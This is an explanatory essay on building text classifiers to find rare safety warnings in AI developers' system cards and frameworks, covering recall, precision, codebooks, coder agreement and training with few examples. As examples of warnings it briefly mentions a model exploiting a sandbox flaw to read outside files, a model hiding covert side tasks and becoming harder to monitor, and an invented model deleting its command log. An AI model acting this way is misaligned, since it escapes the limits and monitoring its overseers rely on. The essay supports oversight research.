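# Finding rare safety warnings in AI developers' documents with text classifiers: should high recall come before precision?

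## The task, and why a classifier that finds nothing can look accurate

A text classifier is a program that sorts passages of text into categories, as a spam filter does with email. Some classifiers are little more than a list of keywords, others are large language models, and many learn their categories from examples that people have labelled by hand. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish long documents about their models, and a few passages in those documents warn of a hazard. People who follow AI safety can use a classifier to pick out passages that may be warnings, and then read those passages themselves.

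The classifier labels each passage, usually a sentence or a short paragraph with its context, as positive or negative. The correct label is positive if human coders judge the passage to be a safety-relevant statement, and negative otherwise. A classifier can miss a warning or raise a false alarm, and a setting that reduces one kind of error usually increases the other. Whether safety work should miss as few warnings as possible and accept the false alarms depends on how rare the warnings are and on what happens to a passage after the classifier flags it.

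### The documents and their readers

The documents come in four main forms: system cards, safety frameworks, risk reports and incident records.

A system card accompanies a new model and describes how the model behaves, which tests the developer ran and what safeguards surround it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the form to the model card, which researchers proposed in 2018 as a short note on what a machine-learning model is for and how to use it responsibly. A system card also covers the product built around the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta publish system cards, while Google relies mainly on model cards and Microsoft on transparency notes. The documents have no standard structure, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out, so readers cannot expect to find the warnings under the same heading in each one.

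System cards are now long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, has 212 numbered pages. Anthropic's card for the preceding pair, published in June 2026, has 317 in its revised version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page without page numbers. It has about 248,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words, including the appendices that OpenAI added in the weeks after publication.

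Much of this text contains no warnings. About 40 of the 212 pages in Anthropic's document report scores on tests of coding, mathematics, office work and similar skills, and the appendix ends with a list of websites that Anthropic blocked during one of those tests. The warnings are scattered among such material and vary in form. In the summary, Anthropic mentions in half a sentence that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running programs) and read files outside it. The section on the incident starts on page 96. Another warning comes at the end of a sentence about the model's abilities. Anthropic writes that the model is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected, "which we take as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor." OpenAI makes a closely related point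 plainly, writing that GPT-6 Astra's "monitorability has decreased", but this is the fifth item in a numbered list of seven, most of which report improvements. A search for the word "monitor" would find both passages, along with a great many that only describe how the companies monitor their models.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do if a model has them. METR, a research group that also tests models itself, counts twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and found that eight of the policies include conditions for halting a model's development. Frameworks change often. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions from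 several developers. For 64% of the material changes, the developer's own account of the revision either omitted the change or mentioned it without giving its direction or substance. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. A language model did the first round of coding and Zhu adjudicated only about a third of the rows individually, so the exact percentages may be imprecise. Still, a reader who relies on the changelog will miss changes, so anyone who screens frameworks has to go through the full text of each new version.

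Risk reports cover a developer's models together and estimate how much danger they pose. Anthropic's February 2026 report assesses how much catastrophic risk its systems pose. Its August successor ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), which adds that a new report appears every three to six months. Incident records, finally, describe what has already gone wrong. Developers write most of them, and outsiders try to establish what the developers left out. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents involving its models, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent the company a follow-up letter asking what the 141,006 runs that Anthropic had reviewed consisted of, and whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents.

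Some of this publication is now required by law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (Senate Bill 53) requires large developers to publish a framework on their websites. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, which can be part of a system card. In the European Union, companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must maintain a safety and security framework and, as Zhu notes, provide each update to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose AI models. They have to publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

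Regulators and auditors consult the frameworks to learn what a company has promised, and researchers score them. A nonprofit called The Midas Project logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Journalists and bloggers read the cards and risk reports on the day they come out, usually in a hurry. Commentators who read them for a living take shortcuts too. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, covers the June card and gives its length as 319 pages. The reviewer passes quickly over what had changed little and admits that at some point one has to "skip over various things". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card for Anthropic's November model, also concentrates on what is new. This is sensible for someone with a week to write, but a hazard that reappears from card to card in slightly different words may get no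 attention.

Most outlets covering Anthropic's August risk report led on the company's decision to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* judged a disclosure in Section 4 to be the most serious. Anthropic reported there that the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Whether or not that ranking is right, the passage was public and described a failed safeguard, and a good screening tool would have flagged it for reporters.

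### Four outcomes and four measures

Once people have settled which passages are positive, a yes-or-no classifier can produce only four outcomes.

| | Positive (a warning) | Negative (anything else) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive (TP): a warning found | False positive (FP): a false alarm |
| Not flagged | False negative (FN): a missed warning | True negative (TN): rightly left alone |

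Write N for the number of all passages, the sum of the four cells. The usual measures are then simple fractions:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{N}\qquad\qquad\text{prevalence}=\frac{TP+FN}{N}$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Accuracy is the share of passages that the classifier labels correctly. Prevalence is the share of passages that are warnings. Recall is the share of warnings that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged passages that are warnings.

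Precision is much easier to measure than recall. Someone can calculate precision by reading every flagged passage. The denominator of recall includes the warnings the classifier missed, which are in text nobody has read. The congressional question about Anthropic's three incidents was about recall, so details of those three could not have answered it.

Now suppose a collection has 20,000 passages, of which 100 are positive. This size is realistic, since a dozen documents as long as the GPT-6 Astra card would supply that many at about 150 characters to a sentence. The prevalence of 0.5% is an assumption, because nobody knows the true figure for a collection until people have coded a sample of it.

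Three hypothetical classifiers search the same documents, which contain 100 warnings. One flags nothing. Classifier A is cautious and flags 80 passages, 60 of them correctly. Classifier B flags 1,000 passages and finds 95 of the warnings.

| | Flags nothing | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages flagged | 0 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Warnings found (TP) | 0 | 60 | 95 |
| False alarms (FP) | 0 | 20 | 905 |
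| Warnings missed (FN) | 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Rightly left alone (TN) | 19,900 | 19,880 | 18,995 |
| Recall | 0% | 60% | 95% |
| Precision | undefined | 75% | 9.5% |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.7% | 95.45% |

The classifier that flags nothing correctly labels 19,900 of the 20,000 passages, so its accuracy is 99.5%, but it is useless because it misses every warning. Classifier B finds nearly every warning, yet its accuracy is four percentage points lower. Someone who compared the two on accuracy alone would choose the one that finds nothing. A developer could make this mistake in good faith, because most machine-learning software reports accuracy by default and 99.5% looks excellent.

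A line of algebra shows when this happens. A classifier that flags nothing makes one error for each positive, TP + FN in all. A working classifier makes FP + FN errors. The difference in accuracy between them is therefore

$$\frac{(TP+FN)-(FP+FN)}{N}=\frac{TP-FP}{N}$$

Missed warnings don't affect how a classifier's accuracy compares with that of one that flags nothing, because both get them wrong. The classifier is more accurate only if it produces more true positives than false positives, which means a precision above 50%. Classifier A has 40 more true positives than false positives in 20,000 passages, so its accuracy is 0.2 percentage points higher. Classifier B has 810 more false positives than true positives, so its accuracy is 4.05 points lower. High recall can't make up for this, because warnings are so rare here that finding all of them would add at most half a point.

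Rarity also explains B's low precision. B wrongly flags 905 of 19,900 negatives, fewer than one in twenty, but there are 199 negatives for every positive, so the false alarms far outnumber the warnings it finds. If 1,000 of the 20,000 passages were positive, B would find 950 warnings with about 864 false alarms at the same error rates, a precision of 52%. A precision figure therefore means little without the prevalence of warnings in the text it came from, and a tool that performed well on a test set rich in warnings may disappoint on whole documents. The same difficulty appears in the documents themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cautions that the company's automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

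### Finley's tornadoes

This problem is much older than machine learning. In the spring of 1884, John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service, issued experimental tornado forecasts for districts east of the Rocky Mountains. For each district and period, Finley forecast whether there would be a tornado. The results were as follows.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
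|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley counted every correct forecast, whether of a tornado or of none, as a success, which gave him 2,708 out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Within months, the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. This follows from the rule about precision. Only 28 of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts came true, and a forecaster whose warnings are wrong more than half the time has lower accuracy than one who never warns. Yet Finley had warned of 28 of the 51 tornadoes, at a time when nobody else was giving warnings. The meteorologist Allan Murphy told the story in *The Finley Affair* (1996), and forecasters still use the table to teach why accuracy can mislead. The same problem occurs in modern software,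 where one language model that screened research papers reached 96% accuracy but found none of the relevant ones.

The replies to Finley also offer several different starting points for a remedy. Gilbert proposed ignoring the correct forecasts of "no tornado" and dividing the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Finley then scores 28/123, or 23%. The logician Charles Sanders Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which Finley had raised a false alarm, which gives 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 52%. Forecasters who never predict a tornado score zero on either measure, as they should.

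On the 20,000 passages, however, Gilbert's measure gives classifier A 50% and classifier B 9%, while Peirce's gives A 60% and B 90%. Both measures give zero to a classifier that flags nothing, but they rank A and B in opposite order because they weight errors differently. Gilbert's counts false alarms and missed warnings equally in the denominator, and B has 905 false alarms. Peirce's divides false alarms by the 19,900 negatives and misses by the 100 positives, so one missed warning lowers the score as much as 199 false alarms. Neither weighting is based on a judgement of how much a missed warning in a system card would matter. Peirce seems to have seen this problem, because the same short paper suggests another approach, which is to assign a gain to each correctly predicted tornado and a loss to each false alarm, then add them up.

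Replacing A with B finds 35 more warnings but flags 920 more passages, about 26 for each additional warning. An analyst at a regulator who will read every flagged passage, and for whom one overlooked safeguard failure could be serious, might accept that extra reading, since B still leaves out 19,000 of the 20,000 passages. For a researcher who counts flags by computer to compare developers, with no one reading the passages, A's count of 80 is closer to the true 100 than B's count of 1,000, although 20 of A's flags are wrong and it misses 40 real warnings.

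The advice to put high recall first is therefore incomplete. Anyone who sets up such a classifier has to decide whether to reduce missed warnings or false alarms first, given how the results will be used, and how many errors of the other kind to accept for each one avoided.

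## Deciding what counts as a safety-relevant statement

A classifier's measured recall depends on which passages human coders marked as positive. The coders decide this by following a codebook, a set of written rules. If the codebook leaves out some kind of warning, the coders won't mark it, and the classifier can miss it without lowering its measured recall.

Classifier B flagged 1,000 of the 20,000 passages and found 95 of the 100 warnings, so its recall was 95% and its precision was 9.5%. If a second team coded the same passages under a broader codebook and marked 300 more as warnings, 105 of which B had flagged, B would have found 200 of 400 warnings. Its recall would fall to 50% and its precision would rise to 20%, although the documents and the flags had not changed.

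Differences this large occur in practice. Gun (2026), in *From Prompt to Variable*, had language models search US companies' annual reports for economic shocks that had affected the company, then counted the stored answers under different rules. With one model, 33.7% of 8,987 reports mentioned a shock when Gun used only the risk-factors section and counted only named events, such as the 2008 financial crisis. The figure was 89.4% when Gun added two more sections and a catch-all label for other economic events. Companies with shocks looked less likely to be in trouble with their lenders under the narrowest rules and more likely under the broadest.

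### The choices in a codebook

The first choice is whether to label sentences or paragraphs. Sentences are quick to check but may make no sense alone. A paragraph provides context, but a warning that takes up only half a sentence can be easy to overlook in it. The choice also affects the number of misses, because overlooking a paragraph with three warning sentences counts as three misses if the unit is a sentence and one if it is a paragraph. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, advise settling the units before anyone starts coding. Otherwise, disagreements about where a passage begins get mixed up with disagreements about what it means.

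Next, the codebook has to list the kinds of statement that count. A developer may describe a hazard, report an observed failure, admit a limitation of its tests, describe a mitigation or commit to a future practice. Observed failures are easy to classify. Mitigations are harder because system cards are full of them and most don't warn of anything, but some reveal that a safeguard used to be missing. Commitments matter much more to a regulator who checks promises than to a reporter looking for incidents.

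The definition must also specify whether harm has to have happened already. Gun's strict test required an actual effect on the company, so a sentence saying that something "could" or "may" affect it failed. A language model that checked a sample of the extracted records accepted 32% of those in one comparison group under the strict test, and 61% once Gun dropped that requirement. A similar rule would miss many warnings in system cards, where developers hedge a great deal. For example, it would exclude Anthropic's remark that its model "may be harder to monitor".

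Three invented passages show how the choices combine. Under the narrow rule, a passage is positive only if it reports unsafe behaviour or a failed safeguard that the developer has observed. Under the broad rule, it is positive if it gives readers reason to think the model or its safeguards might allow harm, whether or not anything has happened.

| Invented passage | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
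| "In two test runs, the model deleted the log of its own commands." | Positive | Positive |
| "Our tests may understate the model's skill at finding software flaws, since we stopped each run after an hour." | Negative | Positive |
| "Since March, the misuse filter has also covered conversations in the staff version." | Negative | Positive |

Coders would argue about the third passage because it describes an improvement but implies that the filter did not cover those conversations before March. If the codebook only said "mitigations do not count", coders would exclude the passage, so the broad rule should specify that a mitigation counts if it reveals an earlier gap.

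The answer may also depend on how much of the text the coder sees. If the sentence before the third passage were "An audit found that the filter had never run there," some coders would mark the passage as positive even under the narrow rule, while others would mark only the sentence about the audit. A workable rule is to show coders the whole paragraph but let them use it only to work out what the passage refers to, so that one warning doesn't lead them to mark all the neighbouring passages as positive.

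Coders can leave some of these questions open by using separate columns to record the kind of statement, whether the harm actually occurred, and whether the wording was hedged. An analyst can then use the same labels to calculate recall under a narrow or broad definition of a safety-relevant statement.

### Measuring agreement between coders

If two coders apply the same codebook to the same passages and mark different ones, the rules are unclear or the coders need more training. The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of passages they labeled the same way. When positives are rare, raw agreement has the same flaw as accuracy.

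Suppose two coders each read 2,000 passages and each mark ten as warnings.

| | Coder 2: positive | Coder 2: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: positive | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Coder 1: negative | 6 | 1,984 | 1,990 |
| Total | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |

They agreed on 1,988 of 2,000 passages, or 99.4%. But of the 16 passages that at least one of them marked as a warning, both marked only four. They would still have agreed on 99% of passages if they had marked none of the same warnings.

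Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of positives but marked passages at random. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for chance agreement,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.994-0.99005}{1-0.99005}\approx 0.40$$

where $p_e = 0.005^2+0.995^2$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

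$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance from all the coders' pooled labels. Alpha allows more than two coders and missing labels. For this table it is also about 0.40, well below the 0.667 that Krippendorff set as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Statisticians have long complained that kappa can be too low when one label dominates. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), which describes a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters agreed on 90.4% of items, but kappa was −0.011 because each rater chose the more common label 95% of the time. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, an article on this paradox, recommends Gwet's AC1 instead, which gave the Bangla raters 0.894. But when warnings are rare, AC1 brings back the original problem of high scores despite disagreement about the warnings. The two coders in the table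 get an AC1 of 0.99, and they would still get 0.99 if they had no warning in common.

Positive agreement is a better supplement. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, describes it as a way to keep shared negatives from dominating the result. It is twice the number of passages both coders marked, divided by the sum of the numbers each coder marked. Here that is 8/20, or 40%. The same formula gives the F1 score, a common measure that combines a classifier's precision and recall. If coder 2 were a classifier and coder 1's labels were the truth, coder 2 would have 40% recall and 40% precision. When trained people agree this little, a classifier's recall on their labels is weak evidence of how well it finds warnings.

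Even experts with detailed instructions disagree a good deal. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had twelve academics record how papers on language processing described their human coding. After pilot rounds and long discussions, the alpha between coders was 0.585. Kunilovskaya and colleagues then used a language model to survey 2,667 coding tasks in 1,603 papers, and found that researchers often don't report how they trained their coders, how they settled disagreements or how far the coders agreed.

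### How the coding rules affected *Silent Revision*

Zhu's study of how developers revise their safety frameworks shows how much one coding rule can affect which statements count. Zhu collected 43 framework versions from twelve developers, including files that a developer had replaced without changing the version label. The unit of analysis was the commitment, a statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice with any strength from "must" to "may". Zhu excluded descriptions of risks and reports of past tests. That rule is reasonable for tracing promises, but it would exclude most of the warnings in a system card.

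Zhu coded each of the 710 commitments as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added in the new version. A change was material if it altered, for instance, the scope of the commitment, a threshold or the strength of the obligation. Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision and coded it as announced, partially announced or silent. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold by AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. The next version referred only to "historical rates", and the announcement described the definitions as "sharpened". Zhu coded this change as partially announced because the announcement mentioned the definitions but not the removal of a number.

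A language model from Anthropic's Claude family made the first pass. Zhu adjudicated 244 of its rows and changed four codes for the direction of change and 56 for the announcement, 46 of them from silent to partially announced. Three fresh runs of the model over all 710 rows agreed well with one another but less well with Zhu's codes, because they coded far more changes as partially announced. Zhu re-examined all 249 rows on which any run had disagreed, had new instances of the model code those rows blind, and reconciled the results. This changed another 125 announcement codes, 84 of them from silent to partially announced.

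The headline rates cover the eight pairs of versions for which the developer had published some account of the changes. Zhu counted 252 of 392 material changes (64%) as silent under the strict rule, which treats partially announced changes as silent, and 118 (30%) under the lenient rule, which does not. Before the re-examination, the rates were 67% and 53%. The lenient rate fell much further because most of the recoding moved changes between "unannounced" and "partially announced", a distinction that affects only the lenient rate.

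Zhu's finding that weakened commitments were more often silent than strengthened ones also depends on this boundary. Under the strict rule, 70% of weakened commitments were silent, against 52% of strengthened ones. Under the lenient rule, the rates were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

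Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty rows as a further check. Their alphas against Zhu's codes were 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced it. Raw agreement was misleading in the blind recoding of the 249 disputed rows. The coders agreed on materiality in 93% of rows, but alpha was 0.43 because nearly all the rows were material, which made chance agreement high.

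Zhu, who wrote the codebook and held the hypothesis, was also the only human to code any of the rows. Agreement among Claude models is good evidence that similar models can apply the rules consistently, but much weaker evidence that an independent reader would distinguish "partially announced" from "silent" in the same way. The finding that developers' accounts leave most changes unmentioned or vague looks well supported at the level of single commitments, but the 30% figure is less certain.

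### Do language models follow the codebook?

A language model can apply a codebook to every passage in a collection, and its labels may match human labels well. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model uses the codebook's definitions. They swapped the definitions in three codebooks for political texts, so that a label such as "rally" came with the definition of another kind of protest. On news reports of protests, the small model Mistral-7B followed the swapped definitions 10.75% of the time and kept to the labels' original meanings 55.8% of the time. Further training on human-coded examples made models keep to the original meanings more often in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 5 to 29 percentage points, but reliably increased use of the supplied definitions in only one.

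The models in that training test had seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, which may follow definitions better. But a team screening documents on a small budget may well use a small model. If the label is "safety-relevant", the model may apply the notion of safety it learned in training instead of the codebook's definition. It will score well on passages where the two agree, so the team will discover the errors only if it tests passages where they differ.

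Letting a model write the codebook raises other problems. Tamme and colleagues gave eight models the same samples from 668 workplace interviews, and the average number of categories in a codebook ranged from 15 to 25, depending on the model. When all eight models then applied one shared codebook, repeated runs of the same model agreed closely, with an average alpha between 0.78 and 0.91, but agreement between different models was only about 0.69. Getting the same answer from repeated runs of one model therefore shows little about whether the answer is right. Tamme and colleagues had no human coding for comparison, so they could not say which codebook was best.

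A model and human labelers sometimes disagree because the codebook is unclear. To check for this, Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, find the category on which a model does worst, read five to ten of the disputed documents, and decide in each case whether the model broke a clear rule, the rule was unclear, or the human label was wrong. They rewrite only the unclear rules, then test the new wording on documents they had set aside.

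One of Tai and Li's codebooks sorted politicians' statements by who got the credit or blame. One rule put statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do in a neutral category, but another allowed credit for future actions, so a sentence could satisfy both. After they resolved the conflict, F1 for statements sharing credit rose from 0.589 to 0.653 on held-out documents. A different revision, written for a second model, improved that model's results but worsened the first model's, so a team that changes models should test its codebook again.

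The original coders, who had trained together over several rounds, reached an alpha of 0.78 with the same codebook. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. Evidently the first team left much of what it knew out of the codebook, which is all a language model has to work from.

Gun's original pipeline rejected a model's whole answer if any quotation in it failed to match the source. Across four models, this left only 77.6% of the risk-factors sections with a usable answer from every model, and the losses were mostly among longer sections. Checking each part of the answer separately raised the share to 98.6%. Rejected answers are missing data, so recording them as "no warning found" creates missed warnings that aren't the classifier's errors.

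### Labels from one coder, and labels corrected afterwards

Many projects have only one coder, as did *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of company reports. One careful coder may be consistent, but nobody can measure agreement between coders, and people overlook things. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what sentences reveal about their speakers, an expert rechecked routine human labels. The labels the original coders applied were nearly always right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of nine labels, but recall was often around 0.5. The expert rechecked mainly cases where coders and a language model disagreed, so the true rate of omissions was probably lower.

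Letting the coder correct their labels after seeing the classifier's answers recovers real omissions, but it also inflates measured recall. Suppose a collection contains 100 warnings. A coder working alone marks 50, a classifier flags 70, and they overlook warnings independently of each other. The classifier will have flagged about 35 of the coder's 50, so its measured recall is 70%, which is correct. Now the coder reviews the disagreements and accepts the 35 warnings that only the classifier had flagged. The list grows to 85 warnings, of which the classifier found 70, so measured recall rises to 82%. The 15 warnings that both overlooked are still missing from the list. If the coder also removes the 15 warnings that only they had marked, measured recall reaches 100%.

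People do defer to a model's suggested labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment in which 410 paid online workers sorted quotations from community conversations by theme. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against labels from people who had worked unaided, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. One rare theme rose from four occurrences to 19 when workers saw the suggestions. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but they did make them agree with one another more often, so high agreement among assisted coders does not show that their labels are accurate.

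Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be harder to sway than online workers. The effect also varies. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people checking labels filled in by a model, found only a weak tendency to let errors stand. The participants who liked AI least were more accurate because they made more corrections.

Corrected labels are still useful for estimating precision. In the example, 35 real warnings would count as false alarms under the coder's original labels. For recall, the original labels are safer, provided the coder made them before seeing any model output. Even these may overstate the classifier's recall, because the coder and the classifier are both likely to miss the same hedged half-sentences. Two coders working separately will catch more of these than one, and a third person can settle their disagreements, as Kunilovskaya and colleagues arranged for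 their own coding.

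## Training a classifier from a few positive examples

If 0.5% of passages are warnings, someone who codes 2,000 can expect to find about ten warnings and 1,990 negatives. Ten examples are very few to learn from, and ordinary training uses them poorly.

### Why training drifts towards "always negative"

Most classifiers give each passage a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the passage is positive. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the average log loss, a penalty that grows as the scores move away from the correct labels:

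$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a warning and 0 for a negative, and $p_i$ is the score. Suppose people have labelled all 20,000 passages, 100 of them as warnings, and every score starts at 0.5. Each passage then adds the same amount, $\ln 2\approx 0.693$, so the warnings account for only 0.5% of the loss. Lowering all the scores reduces the loss on 19,900 passages and increases it on 100, so training starts by lowering them all. A classifier that ignores the text does best by giving every passage a score of 0.005, which yields

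$$L=-(0.005\ln 0.005+0.995\ln 0.995)\approx 0.0265+0.0050=0.0315$$

The loss has fallen by 95%, and the classifier has learned nothing about warnings except that they are rare.

The warnings account for 0.0265 of the remaining loss, which is most of it, so further training can still reduce the loss by separating them from the rest. But ten warnings give the classifier little to learn from. Most software also penalizes large weights to stop the classifier from fitting chance patterns in the sample, and this can keep the scores close to 0.005.

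Even a classifier that has learned a lot may flag nothing. For example, a classifier might give a score of 0.25 to 400 passages, including all 100 warnings, and a score near zero to the rest. Its loss would be about 0.011, a third of the constant score's loss, and its scores would be accurate, since a quarter of the 400 passages are warnings. But most software flags only passages that score above 0.5, so the classifier would have zero recall. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would give it full recall and 25% precision.

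*Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) tested a classifier based on word frequencies on one highly imbalanced dataset. The reported scores imply that the classifier found only about 20% of the life-threatening texts, with a precision of about 79%. The language models Mistral and Llama-2 did better.

The usual remedy is to weight the two classes in the loss:

$$L_w=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[w_1\,y_i\ln p_i+w_0\,(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big],\qquad w_1=\frac{N}{2N_1},\quad w_0=\frac{N}{2N_0}$$

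$N_1$ and $N_0$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. In the example, $w_1$ is 100 and $w_0$ is about 0.5, so one warning counts as much as 199 negatives. The two classes contribute equally to the loss when every score is 0.5, and lowering all the scores no longer reduces it. Including each warning 199 times in the training data has the same effect.

Weighting the ten warnings adds no information, and if a coder marked one of them by mistake, that error also counts 199 times. Weighting also inflates the scores, because the classifier learns as if half of all passages were warnings.

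### Correcting the scores for prevalence

The same inflation occurs when someone trains on equal numbers of warnings and negatives. Bayes' rule gives the correction. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a passage is a warning divided by the probability that it isn't. Let $\Lambda$ be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common a text like this one is among warnings than among negatives. If $\pi_t$ is the prevalence in the training set, $\pi$ the prevalence in the collection, $s$ the classifier's score and $p$ the true probability, then

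$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\Lambda\,\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{p}{1-p}=\Lambda\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes $\Lambda$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\pi_t}{\pi_t}$$

For a training set split evenly between warnings and other passages, the last factor is 1. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9, so at a prevalence of 0.5% the corrected odds are $9\times 0.005/0.995\approx 0.045$. Only about 4.3% of passages that score 0.9 would therefore be warnings.

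| Score after balanced training | Probability at 0.5% prevalence | Probability at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 4.3% | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 83% | 91% |

The correction matters to anyone who sets a threshold by weighing the harm of a false alarm against that of a missed warning. It doesn't change the ranking of the passages, so someone who reads from the top of the list until time runs out will read the same passages either way.

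It also depends on the training passages resembling those in the collection. If someone fills the negative half with tables of coding scores, which are easy to tell from warnings, the classifier isn't trained to separate warnings from descriptions of routine monitoring. It will then give many of those descriptions high scores, and the formula won't correct them.

### Logistic regression on embeddings

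The simplest of the common methods starts with a sentence embedding model, a language model that turns a passage into a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Logistic regression then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. People supply labelled passages and get back a score for every passage in the collection. The method runs on an ordinary computer, and anyone can repeat it exactly.

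When a classifier trained on a few positive examples fails, it has typically learned to detect the topic instead of the warning. "We monitor the model's reasoning" and "the model's reasoning may be harder to monitor" have similar embeddings because they share a topic. With several hundred weights and ten example warnings, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly but classify new passages differently. If seven of the ten warnings concern sandbox escapes, the classifier may just find passages about sandboxes.

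Tuning is also difficult with so few examples. *Automated Chest CT Protocol Selection via Large Language Model Derived Text Embeddings* (2026) describes a classifier of this type for doctors' requests for chest scans. The researchers combined class weights with repetition of the rarer categories, and held out 10% of the training set to choose the strength of the penalty on large weights. With only ten warnings, the same split would leave one to tune on.

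### Contrastive fine-tuning with SetFit

Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*, introduced SetFit, which trains a classifier from a few labelled sentences by first comparing them in pairs. It draws pairs at random and marks each one 1 if both sentences belong to the same class and 0 if they don't. Sixteen sentences make 120 different pairs, so the embedding model has many more examples to train on. This training moves the embeddings of sentences in the same class closer together and those of sentences in different classes further apart. SetFit then embeds the original sentences with the adjusted model and trains a logistic regression classifier on those embeddings.

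With eight examples per class, SetFit scored 62.3 on average across five datasets, compared with 43.0 for standard fine-tuning of a language model three times as large. With 64 examples per class, SetFit's lead shrank from 19.3 points to 5.6. Results with eight examples per class also depended heavily on which examples were chosen. On one dataset of product reviews, the score averaged 40.3, with a standard deviation of 11.8 across ten random draws.

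The method still performs reasonably well compared with newer models. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), a SetFit model with 22 million parameters sorted user requests into eight types with 91.1% accuracy after training on eight examples of each. A prompted language model, GPT-oss-20b, reached 68.8% with no examples and about 79% with four per type. A model trained on the full dataset reached 97.3%.

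The negatives in a system card don't form a natural group, as requests to play music or requests to set an alarm do. They include benchmark scores, descriptions of safeguards and lists of blocked websites, but SetFit trains the model to represent them all as similar. The ten warnings may be just as varied. A classifier trained this way can form one tight group of warnings that resemble the examples and miss the rest.

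### How many negatives to add

A team with ten warnings and 1,990 negatives could train on all 2,000 examples, or on the ten warnings and only ten of the negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026; first presented at a workshop in 2025) tested this choice on activation probes in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. An activation probe is a small classifier whose input is the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text, so it closely resembles logistic regression on embeddings.

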